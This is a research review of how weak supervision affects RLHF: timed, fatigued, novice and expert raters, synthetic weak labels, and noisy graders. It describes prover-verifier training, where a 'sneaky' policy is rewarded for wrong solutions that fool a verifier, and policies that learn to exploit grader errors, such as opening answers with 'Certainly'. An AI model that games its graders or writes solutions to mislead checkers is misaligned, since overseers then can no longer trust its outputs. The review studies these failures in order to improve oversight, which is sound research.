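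The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or outside help. Kirchner and colleagues warned them that they might not have time to read everything and told them to guess if time ran out. One sample item, a puzzle about animals' weights, has more than 250 words including the question. Even at the faster of Bowman and colleagues' reading speeds, reading it takes the full 45 seconds and leaves no time to check the sums. Kirchner and colleagues paid for completed work, did not tell contractors whether their judgments were right, and limited each person to four hours on the task. They collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

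Contractors reliably told the starting policy's right solutions from its wrong ones. They were noticeably slower and less accurate on solutions from the policy trained for correctness. Accuracy dropped most on problems that the policy could not reliably solve.

The reward contained no human error for the policy to exploit, yet timed raters still did worse after training. If the reward had come from human raters, this result would have looked like evidence that weak oversight teaches a model to mislead people. A drop after training therefore does not by itself show an effect of poor oversight, because it can have other causes, such as longer and messier solutions.

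Suppose that timed evaluators accept 30% of a policy's wrong answers before training, 40% after training on gold labels, and 50% after training on hurried raters' labels. The rate rises by 20 points with the hurried labels, but only 10 of those points are due to the hurrying, because training on gold labels also raises it by 10. The size of the rise with gold labels probably depends on the task and the training setup. Wen and colleagues also trained a policy on true correctness, and they report that it misled their evaluators far less often than the policies they trained on imperfect rewards.

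The drop in accuracy in Kirchner and colleagues' study also doesn't mean that contractors approved more wrong solutions. When right and wrong solutions are equally common, a rater who approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones is 85% accurate. Accuracy falls to 70% if the rater starts approving half of the wrong solutions, or if the rater still approves 20% of the wrong solutions but only 60% of the right ones, perhaps because the right ones have become too confusing to trust. In the second case, the model has become less useful but not more misleading.

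The standard of judgment could also have contributed. The program marked a solution by its final answer, while contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid. When a policy reaches the right answer through muddled reasoning, a careful contractor may reject the solution and be marked wrong. This probably happened more often late in training, when the reasoning had deteriorated. A group of contractors with no time limit would have helped separate these explanations. If their accuracy had held up, the solutions were mainly slow to read; otherwise, the problem was in the solutions themselves.

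### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues' second method added a small grader, called the verifier, to the training. In the first stage of each round, the verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers. In the second, the policy (the "prover") is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. The helpful role is rewarded for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that it scores highly. The next verifier trains on both kinds of solution, so it gradually learns to catch errors that earlier verifiers missed. In the run that the contractors evaluated, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the policy's.

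Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting policy's, and the policy solved substantially more problems than it had at the start, though still fewer than the policy trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". They think they may have overstated it, since the first model could reason without having to be legible and a second model could turn that reasoning into a readable solution.

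Here, adding a grader much weaker than the policy made the policy easier for people to oversee. This worked because gold labels remained part of the reward. When Kirchner and colleagues used the verifier's score as the only reward, the policy often learned to fool the verifier, and its accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the policy's size, and solutions were accurate but hard to follow when it was as large as the policy. A weak grader's effect on a policy therefore depends on both how weak the grader is and what else is in the reward.

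### Practice and fatigue

Kirchner and colleagues had already run a pilot, which they describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had one minute to check each solution. Over a month, they saw the solutions in order of training round, starting with the first. Practice could make the later solutions look easier to check, while tiredness or boredom could make them look harder, so the experimenter may mistake a change in the raters for a change in the model.

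QuALITY's timed test shows how large the effect of practice can be. Average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, and Pang and colleagues think the workers found better ways to search. The time limit stayed the same, and easier questions are an unlikely explanation because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that timed workers got wrong. If each round had contained outputs from a later stage of a model's training, the 19-point rise could have been mistaken for an improvement in the model's clarity. Practice mattered less in the single-turn debate study, where workers improved by only about 4 points between their first ten tasks and their last ten.

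Two of Kirchner and colleagues' findings about people depend on the pilot. Contractors got worse at judging the sneaky solutions from round to round, and their accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds of training on the verifier's score alone. Practice normally raises accuracy, so it cannot explain the decline on sneaky solutions, but a month of fatigue could. The second finding is just as hard to interpret, because practice may have hidden a real decline.

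The main campaign avoided most of these problems by assigning solutions at random, balancing them across policies and capping each person's hours. Withholding the right answers probably slowed learning too. Even so, people may tire if they work four hours in one sitting. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a project on political arguments that leave a premise unstated, the annotators consistently reported that they worked less well and got less done after two hours. These are self-reports from five people on a task unlike rating model outputs, so they are only a rough guide to session length.

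Fatigue matters more in training raters than in evaluators, because the reward model learns from it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe how this could happen. They let the score r that a rater implicitly gives an answer depend on the rater's state s, such as rested or strained. The reward model then learns from an average over the states in which people happened to work:

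P(A preferred to B) = average over s of σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

Suppose that answer A is right and B is wrong but persuasive. Rested raters put A ahead by 1 point, so they choose it 73% of the time. Tired raters put A half a point behind and choose it 38% of the time. If half of the labels come from each group, raters choose A about 55% of the time, and the reward model scores A only 0.2 points higher than B. If all the raters are tired, the model scores B higher, and more such labels would only make that result more certain.

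Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis, with a plan to test it, and have not yet measured the effect. They also note that there is less public evidence of strain among people who compare model outputs than among content moderators. But the same reasoning applies to a time limit, which deliberately puts every training rater under the same pressure. If haste pushes raters towards the same wrong answers, hiring more raters will not correct the labels. Pooling votes barely helped Bowman and colleagues' hurried readers, who may have been misled by the same wrong options or may all have been guessing on the questions they had no time to look into.

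Preference datasets usually lack records of time on task, breaks and workload, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, so an experimenter has to collect them from the start. These records are especially useful in a comparison of time limits because hurried raters get through more items per hour. The unhurried group therefore works longer and may tire more if both groups judge the same number of items, while the hurried group gets more practice if both work the same hours. No schedule removes both differences, but the experimenter can at least estimate how much they matter by logging when each rater made each judgment and how many they had already made.

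## Comparing novice and expert raters on the same items

A time limit changes how much of the evidence raters use. An experimenter can instead vary what raters know, by asking novices and experts to judge the same outputs in the same amount of time. This is closer to the situation developers worry about, in which a model answers questions in fields its raters have never studied. But the results are harder to interpret, because an experimenter can randomly assign time limits but not expertise, and experts differ from novices in many ways besides what they know.

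### How the comparison works

Novices and experts judge the same outputs from the same policy under the same instructions. Each label includes its rater's ID. Gold labels that depend on neither group determine who was right when the groups disagree.

Suppose a policy gives 200 wrong answers. Novices approve 80 of them and experts approve 30, so the false positive rates are 40% and 15%. If the novices approved all 30 answers that the experts approved, they made the experts' mistakes and 50 more that better knowledge would probably have prevented. If both groups approved only 12 of the same answers, which is about what chance would produce, their weaknesses are unrelated. A policy trained on one group's labels might then learn to exploit different weaknesses than a policy trained on the other's.

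Rater identifiers show whether a whole group judges badly or a few careless members account for its poor results. They also let the experimenter check whether novices and experts disagree with each other more than experts disagree among themselves. Many public datasets don't allow this analysis. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, considered four datasets of human preferences and could use only two. In PRISM, no two people rated the same item, and HelpSteer2 contains combined scores without rater identifiers.

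The number of raters per item also affects the comparison. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) reports that carefully combined crowd labels matched expert labels on two text-labelling tasks and beat them on a sound-interpretation task. An experimenter who pools labels from many novices but uses one expert per item may therefore find no gap, even if the typical novice is much worse than the typical expert.

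### What differs besides competence

Experts may simply have different tastes from novices. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), people with a graduate degree in creative writing and college-educated general readers compared passages by human writers with passages by a model trained on the complete works of the author it was imitating. When judging writing quality, the trained writers had an estimated 58% chance of preferring the model's passage, compared with 70% for the general readers. Neither group was wrong, since there is no gold label for good prose.

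*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to tell when a difference between novice and expert ratings reflects accuracy. Raters may supply evidence about a fact, extend the designers' judgments to new cases, or decide with some authority on behalf of the public. Expertise makes a label more trustworthy when the rater must say whether a drug dose is safe, but a random sample of people represents the public's view of what is offensive better than a panel of specialists does. A within-task experiment on wrong answers therefore needs factual questions and instructions that ask raters to judge correctness instead of stating a general preference.

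The instructions should also be the same for both groups, which they often aren't. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) compares expert ratings of arguments with those of novices, who had simplified definitions of the qualities they were rating, so some of the disagreement may come from the wording. Experts are also usually paid more, which may make them more careful. Paying some of the novices at the experts' rate would help show how much pay affects the ratings.

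Experimenters cannot rely on people's own descriptions of their expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), paid online workers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Self-described experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the other workers and 80.8% for local students with relevant training. The recruitment site probably hadn't made clear that "expertise" meant knowledge of linguistics. A short test with known answers would have revealed the problem before the main study.

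Even a real gap between novice and expert judgment can change with the model. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that further training on books reduced expert readers' preference for human writing by 45 percentage points and lay readers' preference by 13. Afterwards the two groups no longer differed significantly, possibly because the training removed clichés and awkward phrases that the experts had used to recognise the model's writing. Experimenters should therefore measure the gap on outputs from each trained model as well as from the starting one.

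### MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts

MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, is well suited to comparing groups of raters because two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of answers on a five-point scale. The answers came from six language models. The dataset has no gold labels, so researchers can use it to see that the groups disagree but not which one is right.

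Miranda and colleagues assumed that raters within a group would not vary, but Jha found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time about which answer was better or whether the two were tied. When two raters disagree, neither label has a majority, so the group's label depends on how the analyst resolves the split. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons. In the remaining disagreements, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

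Under other tie-breaking rules, the share of opposite winners across the whole dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%. The lowest figure comes from treating every split group as undecided and dividing the same 265 or so reversals by all 10,461 comparisons. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because cases where the raters within each group all agree are probably easier.

Some of these reversals would occur even if experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable. Suppose every rater in both groups has an 80% chance of choosing answer A and otherwise chooses B. Among comparisons where both pairs of raters are unanimous, the pairs would choose opposite winners 11% of the time by chance. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so this isn't an estimate for MultiPref, but it shows that a 9.2% reversal rate alone isn't evidence that the groups differ.

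A better test would use the comparisons in which two of the four raters chose A and two chose B. If expertise made no difference, the two experts would agree a third of the time. A much higher share would be evidence of a difference between experts and novices. Jha does not report this figure.

The six MultiPref models rank in the same order by win rate whether experts or crowdworkers provide the labels. Jha also found matching rankings in MT-Bench, another benchmark, where its creators and recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons. But six models are a weak test of whether the choice of raters affects rankings. Switching from experts to crowdworkers typically changed a MultiPref model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and the two closest models, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. Jha estimates that at least one model would change rank in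 28% of cases with six models and 86% with ten.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same Chinese-to-English translations on the same scale. The translations came from two human translators and eight machine translation systems. The professionals ranked the humans first and second, while the crowdworkers ranked a machine first and the humans second and seventh. Noise may explain part of this difference, because each sentence had three ratings from professionals but one from a crowdworker.

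### Which group a model judge resembles

Experimenters often use a language model in place of human raters, so it matters whose judgments the model reproduces. Jha had three open-weight models judge MultiPref comparisons. The models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

Those figures exclude the 24% to 45% of comparisons on which a judge reversed its verdict when Jha swapped the order of the two answers. When these are included, the differences shrink to between 2 and 4 points, and two of the three are no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Jha at first attributed the lean towards crowdworkers to noise in the labels, but withdrew this explanation because the most consistent judge had the smallest lean. The judges may instead have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during training, which Jha could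 not check.

Other evidence is mixed. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), most of eight models judged consumer contracts more like lay people than like legal professionals. But *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4 agreed with trained internal raters on 64% of 85 items and with external raters on 44%. The researchers picked mostly items on which the two groups disagreed, so these percentages would not hold for ordinary data. An experimenter who wants to use a model in place of experts should first compare it with both experts and non-experts on the same task.

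### How differences that cancel in a ranking can affect a reward model

Novices and experts can disagree on individual comparisons and still produce the same ranking of models, because a ranking averages over many comparisons. Suppose they pick opposite winners in 100 of 1,000 comparisons between models X and Y. If novices prefer X's answer in 50 of these and Y's in the other 50, each model has the same number of wins under either group's labels, so the ranking stays the same. A reward model learns from each comparison, so the 100 differing labels can still affect it.

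Suppose that novices chose the more confident answer in all 100 cases. Both models sometimes write the more confident answer, so this preference doesn't favour either model overall. But the novices' labels would give the reward model 100 examples where the more confident answer was preferred and experts would have chosen the other one, so the policy may become more confident on every kind of prompt. If the 100 reversals followed no pattern, they would mostly act as noise, and the reward model would score good and bad answers closer together without favouring any particular kind of mistake.

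Jha conjectures that these group differences would lead to a worse reward model, but tested the model judges without training a reward model. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) did train reward models on MultiPref, but pooled both groups' labels. Accounting for how much the four raters agreed on each comparison raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 points. Disagreement on individual items therefore contains information that affects what a reward model learns, but this result doesn't show whether it matters who disagreed.

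There is better evidence that non-experts make the kind of systematic mistake in the example. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models sound more or less sure of themselves. Crowdworkers then checked the outputs for factual errors and could use Wikipedia and Google. Hosking and colleagues acted as the "experts" and checked 300 of the outputs. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group reported a factual error, excluding refusals.

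| How the model was told to sound | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The experts found the most errors in the authoritative outputs, while the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' judgments could therefore learn to favour the style in which experts found the most errors. However, the experts had designed the study and knew what it was testing, and no independent gold labels confirm their judgments. They may also have spent longer on each output than the crowdworkers, who earned 60 pence per pair, so the gap could reflect effort as much as knowledge.

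### A measured gap in correctness

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard for people outside the field, even with web access. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same fields then answered them, as did skilled non-experts who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields. The experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, according to From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*.

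Each question has four options, so after the correction for guessing used earlier for QuALITY, experts knew the answer to about 53% of questions and non-experts to about 12%. Both groups had advanced training, so differences in general ability or familiarity with research are unlikely to explain the gap.

The questions are so hard that some of the experts' apparent errors may be errors in the answer key. Expert agreement with the key rises to 74% if it includes questions on which an expert later acknowledged a clear mistake. The other 26% could be faulty questions or mistakes that the experts didn't recognise. GPQA Diamond, the most widely used subset, includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other got wrong through a demonstrable mistake. This selection inflates those experts' accuracy on Diamond, so an experimenter would need new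 experts to measure the gap between experts and novices there.

As with MMLU, the gap could differ when people judge a policy's answers instead of choosing their own. A convincing explanation might help non-experts by giving them something to check, or it might mislead them.

A small model such as Qwen3 8B would suit the experiment better as the policy than a top-scoring model. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because scores are so high.

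### When the experts are wrong or disagree

Experts miss errors too, so their labels are imperfect gold labels. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors, so using their verdicts as gold labels would have counted more than half of the errors as correct. They also wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

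Planting errors also provides gold labels without relying on experts. *DeepFact* (2026) describes altering sentences from AI-written research reports to introduce a false claim or a faulty citation. The researchers mixed these into the claims that experts were checking, along with narrow claims they had confirmed against the cited source. Creating these items takes little specialist knowledge. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a trained policy would make, so they are better for measuring raters' competence than how misleading a policy has become.

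Experts can also disagree without anyone having made a factual mistake. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same detailed scoring guide. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when one rater's score barely helps predict another's. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the aspects the psychiatrists rated, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum for acceptable agreement.

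Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage. Some psychiatrists also scored consistently higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they explained their ratings through different approaches to treatment. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their scores might produce a rating that fits none of these approaches, and adding more psychiatrists would not necessarily bring the average closer to a right answer.

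Psychiatric expertise is still useful. In *MentalHospital* (2026), which uses simulated consultations, human experts outscored medical trainees on all five objective measures, by 4 to 21 percentage points. Expertise probably matters most when a case has a recorded answer, such as a diagnosis, and its effect is probably less predictable when raters must choose the best of several defensible replies. Jafari and colleagues' study included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common such disagreement is, but it shows that shared training and a common scoring guide don't prevent it.

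The same problem can affect tasks that appear to have definite answers. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a review by Scale AI found that experts disagreed on about 18% of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

In a training experiment, this kind of disagreement means the choice of experts could change the policy almost as much as replacing them with novices. The experimenter can check for this by randomly splitting the experts in half and training a reward model on each half's labels. The difference between novice-trained and expert-trained reward models should be clearly larger than the difference between the two expert-trained ones.

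### Training on each group's labels

A literature search found no study that trains one policy on novices' labels and another on experts' labels for the same prompts, then scores both against gold labels. The closest precedent, *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016), compared classifiers trained on expert labels with classifiers trained on amateur labels for detecting hate speech on Twitter. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) reports that the expert-trained classifiers did better, and warns that researchers in this field often call their annotators experts without explaining what qualifies them.

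Like reward models, Waseem's classifiers learned to reproduce people's judgments. But they were not used to train a policy, so no training process rewarded text that exploited their mistakes. A small difference in accuracy between two reward models might lead to a large difference between the policies trained on them with reinforcement learning, or to no difference if those policies never produce text that the reward models misjudge.

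Other researchers try to correct for differences in skill during training. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) tested RLHF with simulated teachers of varying expertise. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability that each annotator's label is right. *RE-PO* (2025) applies a similar idea to MultiPref's 227 annotators and rates most of them as highly reliable, but a persistent minority much lower. Without gold labels, though, a low rating could belong to a careless crowdworker or to an expert who noticed errors that the others missed.

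Existing data supports only part of the missing experiment. MultiPref has separate expert and crowd labels for the same answers, so researchers could train a reward model on each, but they could not tell which of the resulting policies was more often correct. GPQA has an answer key, but its experts and non-experts answered questions instead of comparing a policy's outputs. The simplest option is probably to collect new comparisons from both groups on GPQA answers written by a small model.

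## Making synthetic weak labels with errors of a known kind

Human labels are expensive, and experimenters cannot choose which mistakes the labels contain. Synthetic weak labels solve both problems, though their mistakes may differ from the ones people make. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) spent about $3,000 on human comparisons of answers to 10,000 instructions, whereas comparisons by language models cost $6 per thousand.

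An experimenter can have a smaller model supply the labels, flip some of the gold labels, or grade answers with an incomplete check.

### Labels from a smaller model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out a recipe that others can follow on any task with gold labels:

1. Train a small model on the gold labels for some of the questions.
2. Have the small model label questions it has not seen. These are the weak labels.
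3. Train a stronger model on the weak labels.
4. Train another copy of the stronger model on gold labels, to find out how well it could have done.

In an RLHF experiment, the small model would judge the policy's answers, and its judgments would be used either to train the reward model or directly as the reward.

The experimenter can choose the small model's size to control roughly how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. Like human errors, the model's errors have a pattern, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same kind of question. But a small model fails because it lacks ability, while a hurried person fails because they have not read the whole story, so the two may find different questions hard. Burns and colleagues note that a chess puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model, and vice versa.

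They also warn that small-model labels may make weak supervision look less harmful than it is. A strong model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may be good at predicting what a person would mistakenly approve. Its training gives it less reason to learn how a small model errs.

### Gold labels with a chosen share flipped

The experimenter reverses a random subset of the gold labels, so that "right" becomes "wrong" or the losing answer in a comparison becomes the winner. Using one flipping rate for right answers and another for wrong ones sets the true and false positive rates exactly, which neither of the other methods can do.

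The experimenter must also decide whether to flip labels once and store them or to redraw the flips every time a question comes up in training. A stored flip trains the policy on the same error each time, while redrawn flips partly cancel out.

Human errors are rarely this random. Dubois and colleagues found that people preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. Flipping a random quarter of those labels would lower the figure to 56%, so random flips weaken a human bias. To imitate a bias, the experimenter has to choose which labels to flip based on some feature of the answers, such as their length.

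### An incomplete automatic check

For code, the experimenter can treat the full set of unit tests as the gold standard but base the policy's reward on only a few easy ones, as Wen and colleagues did with two tests per problem. The experimenter can then run the full set to find which rewarded programs were wrong.

Any program that passes every test also passes the easy ones, so this grader never rejects a program that the gold standard accepts, and all its errors are false positives. Unlike an incomplete check such as this one, human raters also reject correct answers.

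This method lets the experimenter control what goes unchecked. For example, if the easy tests include no large inputs, every program that fails only because it is too slow will pass. A hurried programmer might well miss the same fault. But a person who read the code would probably notice a program that passes the tests by simply printing the expected outputs. The false positive rate can also change during training as the policy writes different programs, so the experimenter has to keep measuring it.

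### Equal error rates with different results

Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that the share of wrong labels alone does not predict what a model will learn from them. They used models from the GPT-4 family and 22 language datasets converted into two-way classification tasks. For each dataset, they made several sets of labels with exactly as many errors as a small model had made. In one set, the errors fell on random questions. In others, they fell on the longest questions, the shortest, those a strong model trained on gold labels was least sure about, or those it got right with the most confidence.

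The strong models trained on these sets performed very differently, even though the labels were equally accurate. With a small model's labels, the strong model often improved at first during training and then began to copy the errors. It copied errors much sooner when they fell on the longest questions, which is an easy rule to learn. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout.

Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

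share recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − small model) / (strong model trained on gold labels − small model)

If the small model scores 60%, the strong model could reach 90%, and weak labels take it to 75%, the share recovered is 0.5.

Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question that gave the small model's verdict and asked for the strong model's view, so the strong model could match every label by repeating the verdict. The average share recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With an extra training objective that encourages confident predictions, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. The labels and their error rate were the same in both versions, so the loss came from making the errors easy to copy.

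Burns and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in a smaller experiment on science questions. They built weak graders that used only some of the strong model's features, so the strong model could reproduce the graders' errors. Trained on these graders' labels, the strong model did little better than the graders. Trained on gold labels that had been randomly flipped to the same accuracy, it became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, it filtered out the random flips but performed about as well as the weak grader, so it had kept that grader's mistakes.

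These strong models only had to reproduce labels. A policy in reinforcement learning also determines which answers the grader sees, so it can learn to produce answers that the grader misjudges.

### What random flips do to a reward model

Dubois and colleagues studied flipped labels in a pipeline closer to RLHF. They had thirteen simulated raters, made from three language models with different prompts, compare answers by a 7-billion-parameter model, then replaced half of the verdicts with coin tosses. Half of the tosses agreed with the original verdict, so 25% of the labels were flipped. The labels before flipping were the simulated raters' preferences, not gold labels.

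They trained separate reward models on labels with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% flipped. To optimise against each reward model, they generated many answers to each instruction and kept the one it scored highest. They then measured how often the simulated raters preferred that answer to one from an older OpenAI model. With no flips, choosing from more answers kept raising this win rate. With 25% flipped, the lowest share they tested that produced a decline, the win rate rose and then fell, which is the usual sign that answers are being selected for the reward model's errors. The decline generally grew with the share of flips.

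A reward model trained on noisy labels predicts raters' preferences less accurately, and it stays fixed while answers are being chosen. If it overrates a certain kind of answer, it does so every time. Random errors in the labels can therefore become repeatable errors in the reward, so flipping labels before training a reward model is quite different from flipping the rewards themselves during reinforcement learning.

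Dubois and colleagues chose the 25% flip rate because it reproduced the rise and fall seen with human labels, so it isn't a measurement of how often people err. The simulated raters with added flips disagreed with their own majority vote 43% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 26% for simulated raters without the flips.

Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on the noisy simulated labels to the older OpenAI model 43% of the time, about the same as before training (44%). The win rate was 50% for a policy trained on the steadier labels of a single GPT-4 rater and 55% for one trained on human labels. The noisy labels also came from a more varied group of raters, so the flips may not explain all of the difference from the GPT-4 result.

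### J and the direction of training

Later work removed the reward model and flipped the grader's verdicts during reinforcement learning. Much of it uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of answers to one question and the grader gives each a 1 or a 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

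Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the grader makes random mistakes. Right answers receive an average reward equal to the true positive rate, and wrong answers receive an average reward equal to the false positive rate. The difference, which statisticians call Youden's index, is

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a J of 0. Training improves the policy when J is positive, because right answers then tend to score above the group's average, and makes it worse when J is negative.

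In the simplest version of the model, p is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, η is the learning rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

rate of change of p = −η × J × p²(1 − p)² / σ

The sign of J sets the direction of learning, and noise that leaves J positive only slows it. Because of the terms p² and (1 − p)², a policy learns little from questions it nearly always gets right or wrong. If training also penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point, as RLHF usually does, the policy settles at an error rate that depends on J, so a noisy grader can leave it permanently less accurate.

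Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with no drift penalty and five runs per grader. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | True positive rate | False positive rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
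| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction changed where the theory predicted. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the noisy graders would eventually have led to the same accuracy as the perfect one.

Of the two graders with a J of 0.3, the one that accepted 70% of wrong programs did worse. The formula can account for this through σ. On a question that the policy gets wrong 87% of the time, rewards vary less under the grader with no false positives, so the formula predicts that the policy learns more than twice as fast with that grader as with the other. The real advantage was probably smaller, because the grader with no false positives would give a 0 to all eight programs in a group about 73% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from such a group.

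### Two graders with the same J

Suppose a lenient grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while a strict grader accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Both have a J of 0.6. Given 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the lenient grader accepts 450 right and 150 wrong, and the strict grader accepts 350 right and 50 wrong. Each grades 800 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but the lenient grader accepts three times as many wrong ones.

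The two graders are equally accurate only when half the answers are wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, as they might be early in training on a hard task, the lenient grader's accuracy falls to 72% and the strict grader's rises to 88%. Wrong answers then make up 75% of the answers the lenient grader rewards and 56% of those the strict grader rewards.

According to the formula, a model learns equally fast from both graders when half of the answers are wrong. It learns 31% faster from the strict grader when 90% are wrong, and 31% faster from the lenient grader when 10% are wrong. So J alone is little reason to prefer either grader for a whole training run.

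But the formula treats all wrong answers alike. If the lenient grader's 150 false positives are scattered at random, they contain no pattern for the policy to learn, but if most of them are answers with an invented quotation, the policy can learn to invent quotations. Two sets of weak labels with the same accuracy, or the same J, can therefore differ in whether their errors form a pattern the policy can learn.

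### Random errors in coding rewards

Plesner and colleagues varied how random errors were grouped while keeping the error rate the same. Their policies wrote groups of programs for the Python problems in MBPP, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. In each of four conditions, they flipped 10% of the test results, either individually, for all of a program's tests together, for one test across every program in the group, or for the whole group at once. The average reward for a program of given quality was the same in all four conditions.

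The table shows the final score on problems held back from training, measured with the accurate tests. The score is the average share of tests passed, minus a penalty for answers in the wrong format.

| Results flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, every program | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One program, every test | 0.863 | 0.835 |
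| Single results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping the whole group did the least harm. It reverses the ranking of the programs, but only in one group in ten. The other nine push the policy in the right direction, which leaves about 80% of the normal learning signal. Errors on individual programs also distort the comparisons within a group. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

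Qwen3 8B tolerated much more of the whole-group noise. Its average score late in training was within 1 point of the noise-free result at flipping rates up to 20%, 2 points below it at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The smaller differences are uncertain, since the data at 20% are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader, compared with 0.900 for training on the real tests. The smaller grader may have made more errors or more harmful kinds of errors, but these two runs don't distinguish between those explanations.

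The experimenters drew new random flips every time a problem came up, so a policy could not learn to trigger a particular mistake. Their results are good evidence that random grading errors often do little harm, but we can't infer much from them about a rater who consistently misses the same things.

### Errors a policy can find and repeat

*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, concludes that the harm from a grading error depends mainly on whether the policy can find the error and repeat it. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that a policy can trigger at will may stop its progress or destroy its accuracy, even if they are rare at first.

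A high J does not rule out this danger. A grader might accept every right answer and reject every wrong one except those that begin with "Certainly". If 1% of the policy's wrong answers begin that way, the grader's J is 0.99. Once the policy begins every answer with "Certainly", the same grader accepts everything and its J falls to 0.

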